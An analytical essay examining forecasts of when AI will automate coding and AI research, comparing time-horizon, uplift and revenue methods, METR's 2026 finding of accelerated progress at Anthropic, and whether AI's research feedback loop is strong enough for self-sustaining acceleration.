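The model derives the compute requirement for an automated coder from METR's time horizons. It estimates how the horizon grows with effective compute, then extrapolates to find the effective compute at which the horizon reaches a chosen threshold. As in the older models, the arrival date then depends on how fast effective compute grows, so a forecaster who expects chip production to slow down will get a later date.

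AI Futures Project considers this better evidence than comparisons with the brain, but the forecaster still has to choose a threshold and decide whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier, because an AI that beats people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo found that assuming equally hard doublings moved his forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Also shortening the doubling time to about four months moved it back to 2030.

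A comparison with the project's own model from April 2025 gives a rough idea of what else matters. The new model predicts full coding automation about five years later:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New estimates of how time horizons grow | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as an input to research | about 1 year |

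Part of the first change corrects a mistake in the older model, which ignored diminishing returns. That model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reaches similar conclusions with far fewer settings. Its predicted date changes most when the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster or when automation proceeds more slowly. The other settings have modest effects. The agreement between the two models is good evidence that the result does not depend on the larger model's details, but weaker evidence that their shared assumptions are correct.

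### How often takeoff is slow

With the settings of Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, AI goes from automated coder to superintelligence within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%. In the other 57%, AI takes longer or never reaches superintelligence. Lifland raises these probabilities to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

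The fastest takeoffs usually happen only if improvements in research taste alone can accelerate progress. AI Futures Project measures this by comparing how long successive doublings of research speed take once AI does all the research. In its model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In Jones's equation, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so the median case corresponds to an r of about 0.79. Doublings get faster in 38% of AI Futures Project's simulations, compared with the 49% of Tadepalli's simulations that met both of his conditions for acceleration.

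So in the median case, taste alone doesn't cause a software explosion. Takeoff can still be fast, because the company keeps adding chips and coding automation still helps a little. In August 2026, AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs that put software improvements into use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its model.

### What the threshold is worth

In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, measured at 80% reliability. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change to the impressive performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at a constant doubling time of four months, the lower threshold moves his forecast date about six months earlier.

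That is a modest change, but it came from an impression of one AI system, not from a measurement of what full coding automation requires. The plausible range is much wider. In December, Kokotajlo had wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether AI would need a 100-year one. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take 3.4 years at the same pace.

The starting point is uncertain too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the newest systems are hard to tell apart because they can do nearly all of METR's test tasks.

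Time horizons therefore narrow the uncertainty about the requirement to a few years, whereas Cotra's biological anchors were decades apart. This holds only if some finite horizon is enough, which AI Futures Project doubts.

### Two other ways to set it

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two alternatives. The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that the gain over unaided work, which is the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

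These are the dates that different inputs give, counting from August 2026:

| Current uplift | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | April 2030 |

The full model implies a threshold of 32, so uncertainty about the threshold matters less here than for time horizons. The current uplift matters more. The two lowest values come from a METR study, and METR thinks the study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose answers rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, after a correction for an unusually capable model.

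A reader of the August update objected that even a large speedup cannot show when a company could do without programmers. People using AI might work 20 times as fast, yet AI alone would achieve nothing if there were one essential task that only people could do. The full model avoids this problem only by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task, which may be true but is not supported by the uplift trend.

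The second alternative extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Revenue is more loosely linked to automation, because it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the agreement deserves only limited weight, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

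### The November revision

The forecasts changed sharply in November 2026, after METR reported on AI research at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its AI development, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

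*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases a new forecast on this estimate. It reports that METR would not be surprised by any speedup between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a 1.7-fold speedup. That put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's April 2025 scenario in which AI fully automates coding around the start of 2027.

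| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026, automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026, superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman AI researcher is the harder milestone, so the last change is even larger than it looks. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who had the group's earliest forecasts, gave only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

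A revision this large is hard to justify with one estimate whose range starts at 1.3. At that value, AI would have sped up progress only about 1.2-fold, which people who followed the field closely already expected. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold for the year. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems closer to what the evidence supports, though a superhuman AI researcher within about a year would still be extraordinary.

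### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research is strong enough to make progress accelerate by itself. Their condition adds up two feedback loops. In one, existing technology makes further improvements harder or easier to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort. In Jones's notation, the sum is:

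$$(1-\beta) + \lambda\, e_R\, e_C > 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r \times e_R \times e_C > 1$$

Here e_C is how strongly AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and e_R is how strongly research effort responds to capability. When e_R × e_C equals 1, the condition simplifies to r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take its exponential, so that adding one point multiplies capability by a fixed factor. They then estimate two of the three quantities:

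- They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each grown about threefold a year.
- They set e_C at 6.5, from the relationship between training compute and index scores. At this value, a tenfold increase in efficiency adds about 15 points.

The remaining quantity, e_R, must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

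One estimate of the actual gain compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. In 2026, Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop appears too weak to sustain acceleration.

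The comparison is very rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes people's labour, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, research effort rises by only about 3% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r:

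| r | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 16% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.07 | 14% |
| 1.39 | 11% |
| 1.89 | 8% |

At Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, 1.89, a 9% gain would be enough, but that estimate leaves out compute as a research input. The true r could also be below 1 if research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues did not include this growth because they did not know how much of research spending it represented. e_C is also uncertain, because its value rests on the assumption that better algorithms and more compute raise capability in the same way at every scale.

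The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the productivity gain per point has probably been rising. As a rough check from the uplift trends, if the index rises 15 points a year and the gain from AI doubles every five months, the productivity gain per point approaches 11% as uplift grows. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, it approaches 16%, just above the threshold at r = 1. The calibration is therefore decent evidence against self-sustaining acceleration over the period it covers, but it provides little evidence about 2027. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

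### What companies measure

AI companies have started to publish their own figures on automated research:

| Company and period | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March to August 2026 | Share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision | from 1% to 26% |
| OpenAI, March to October 2026 | Success on research tasks that take people two to four hours | from 23% to 46% |
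| OpenAI, March to October 2026 | Success on research tasks that take people four to eight hours | from 13% to 35% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | The median researcher's daily use of AI agents, at public prices | $2,400, up 62% in a month |

Chan and colleagues report the Anthropic figures, which measure the share of work that AI does rather than how much faster research has become. AI might have taken over the easiest work first, and some of what it does might be work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

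The other three rows come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. OpenAI says people remain central to its research.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as a full team without them, the agents are worth a 1.7-fold increase in staff. With labour's weight at one-third, that would raise research effort by about 20%. The compute answer implies about 27%. Both figures may be too low if researchers assumed they could fall back on older agents, but they suggest a much smaller effect than Anthropic's fourfold survey result.

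None of these measurements gives r, because none covers the growth of both efficiency and total research effort. The company figures mostly describe how much AI contributes to effort, while METR's estimate describes the pace of progress. Estimating r from both would also require knowing how much companies spend on each input, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

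Progress could even speed up while r falls. Suppose research effort and efficiency both used to triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. If a surge in AI labour made effort grow 27-fold a year and efficiency ninefold, progress would be twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, but r would fall to about 0.67.

### Naam's case against the extrapolations

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI's performance on real work inside AI companies, which is messier than METR's test tasks, contradicts forecasts based on time horizons. Naam finds that the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time at OpenAI are much shorter than those forecasts imply, and that their length grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted.

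OpenAI's figures support the first point. In October, agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, although Opus 4.6 had reached a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks early in the year.

The evidence on growth is mixed. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so task length at that level of success more than doubled in seven months. Fitting a standard success curve to the four figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, close to the pace the AI Futures Project assumes. But in the same fit, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes.

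This calculation extrapolates well beyond the task lengths in the data, so the exact numbers mean little. But it suggests how both sides could be right. AI may be getting much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at fairly short ones. That would be a serious problem for forecasts that require 80% reliability, and for companies hoping to remove people from their research. It would matter less where AI can try a task many times and easily check which attempt worked.

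Naam's evidence also leaves out Anthropic, because the company has not published comparable data. Anthropic is where METR found the twofold acceleration.

### Early acceleration or a temporary boost?

The case for early acceleration rests mainly on the timing and on agreement among several kinds of evidence. Progress at Anthropic sped up as AI took over more of its research, and employees there and at OpenAI say that AI makes them more productive. As thezvi explains, Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one jump with Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding its unreleased models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold, and the faster pace looked less like a single jump. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published in September, had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold.

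AI-assisted research may also be improving in quality. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. If this reflects better research taste, it is directly relevant to the second stage of the AI Futures Model.

Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version of METR's report, saying the evidence could help competitors. thezvi notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes, and the claim of early acceleration depends on that separation.

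Larger training runs are the most important alternative explanation. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 index points, a year of doubled progress would add about 15 extra points. A company could get those points without extra algorithmic progress by making its largest run ten times bigger than it would have been on the usual trend. It could do this once by giving that run a much larger share of its chips. In August, Brendan Halstead of AI Futures Project mentioned rumours of unused potential in pretraining that might cause unusually fast progress in 2026.

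Reinforcement learning could have had a similar effect. Kokotajlo pointed out in December 2025 that companies had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for it since 2024, and that this growth would have to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the training budget. He thought this scale-up explained the faster growth of time horizons since 2024 better than an approaching explosion did. METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already includes much of that boost, so reinforcement learning would need to have added even more since then to explain the latest speedup.

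The speedup may also be limited to what tests measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate progress first on narrow, easily checked tasks, such as making training more efficient. These improvements could raise benchmark scores without giving AI better judgement or the ability to learn new kinds of work quickly. The researchers also warn that AI working alone on such problems may soon run out of easy gains.

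Even if METR is right about the cause, progress can speed up without the acceleration being self-sustaining. Suppose AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast by speeding up only software, which accounts for about half of progress. Software progress must then be about 2.4 times as fast as before. Over the 16 index points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that requires research effort to grow by an average of about 5% per point if λ is 1, or 11% if λ is 0.5. Both are below the 15% threshold at r = 1, although the most recent gains could be higher than the average.

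The two explanations imply different paces of progress in 2027. If the boost came from a larger training run or a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, progress should return to its earlier pace once that expansion ends. If AI labour caused it but r is below 1, progress should stay faster for a while and then slow as ideas get harder to find. If the acceleration is self-sustaining, the pace should keep rising even when staff and training compute hardly grow. One year at twice the usual pace is not enough to tell which of these is happening, especially while companies are still rapidly adding chips.
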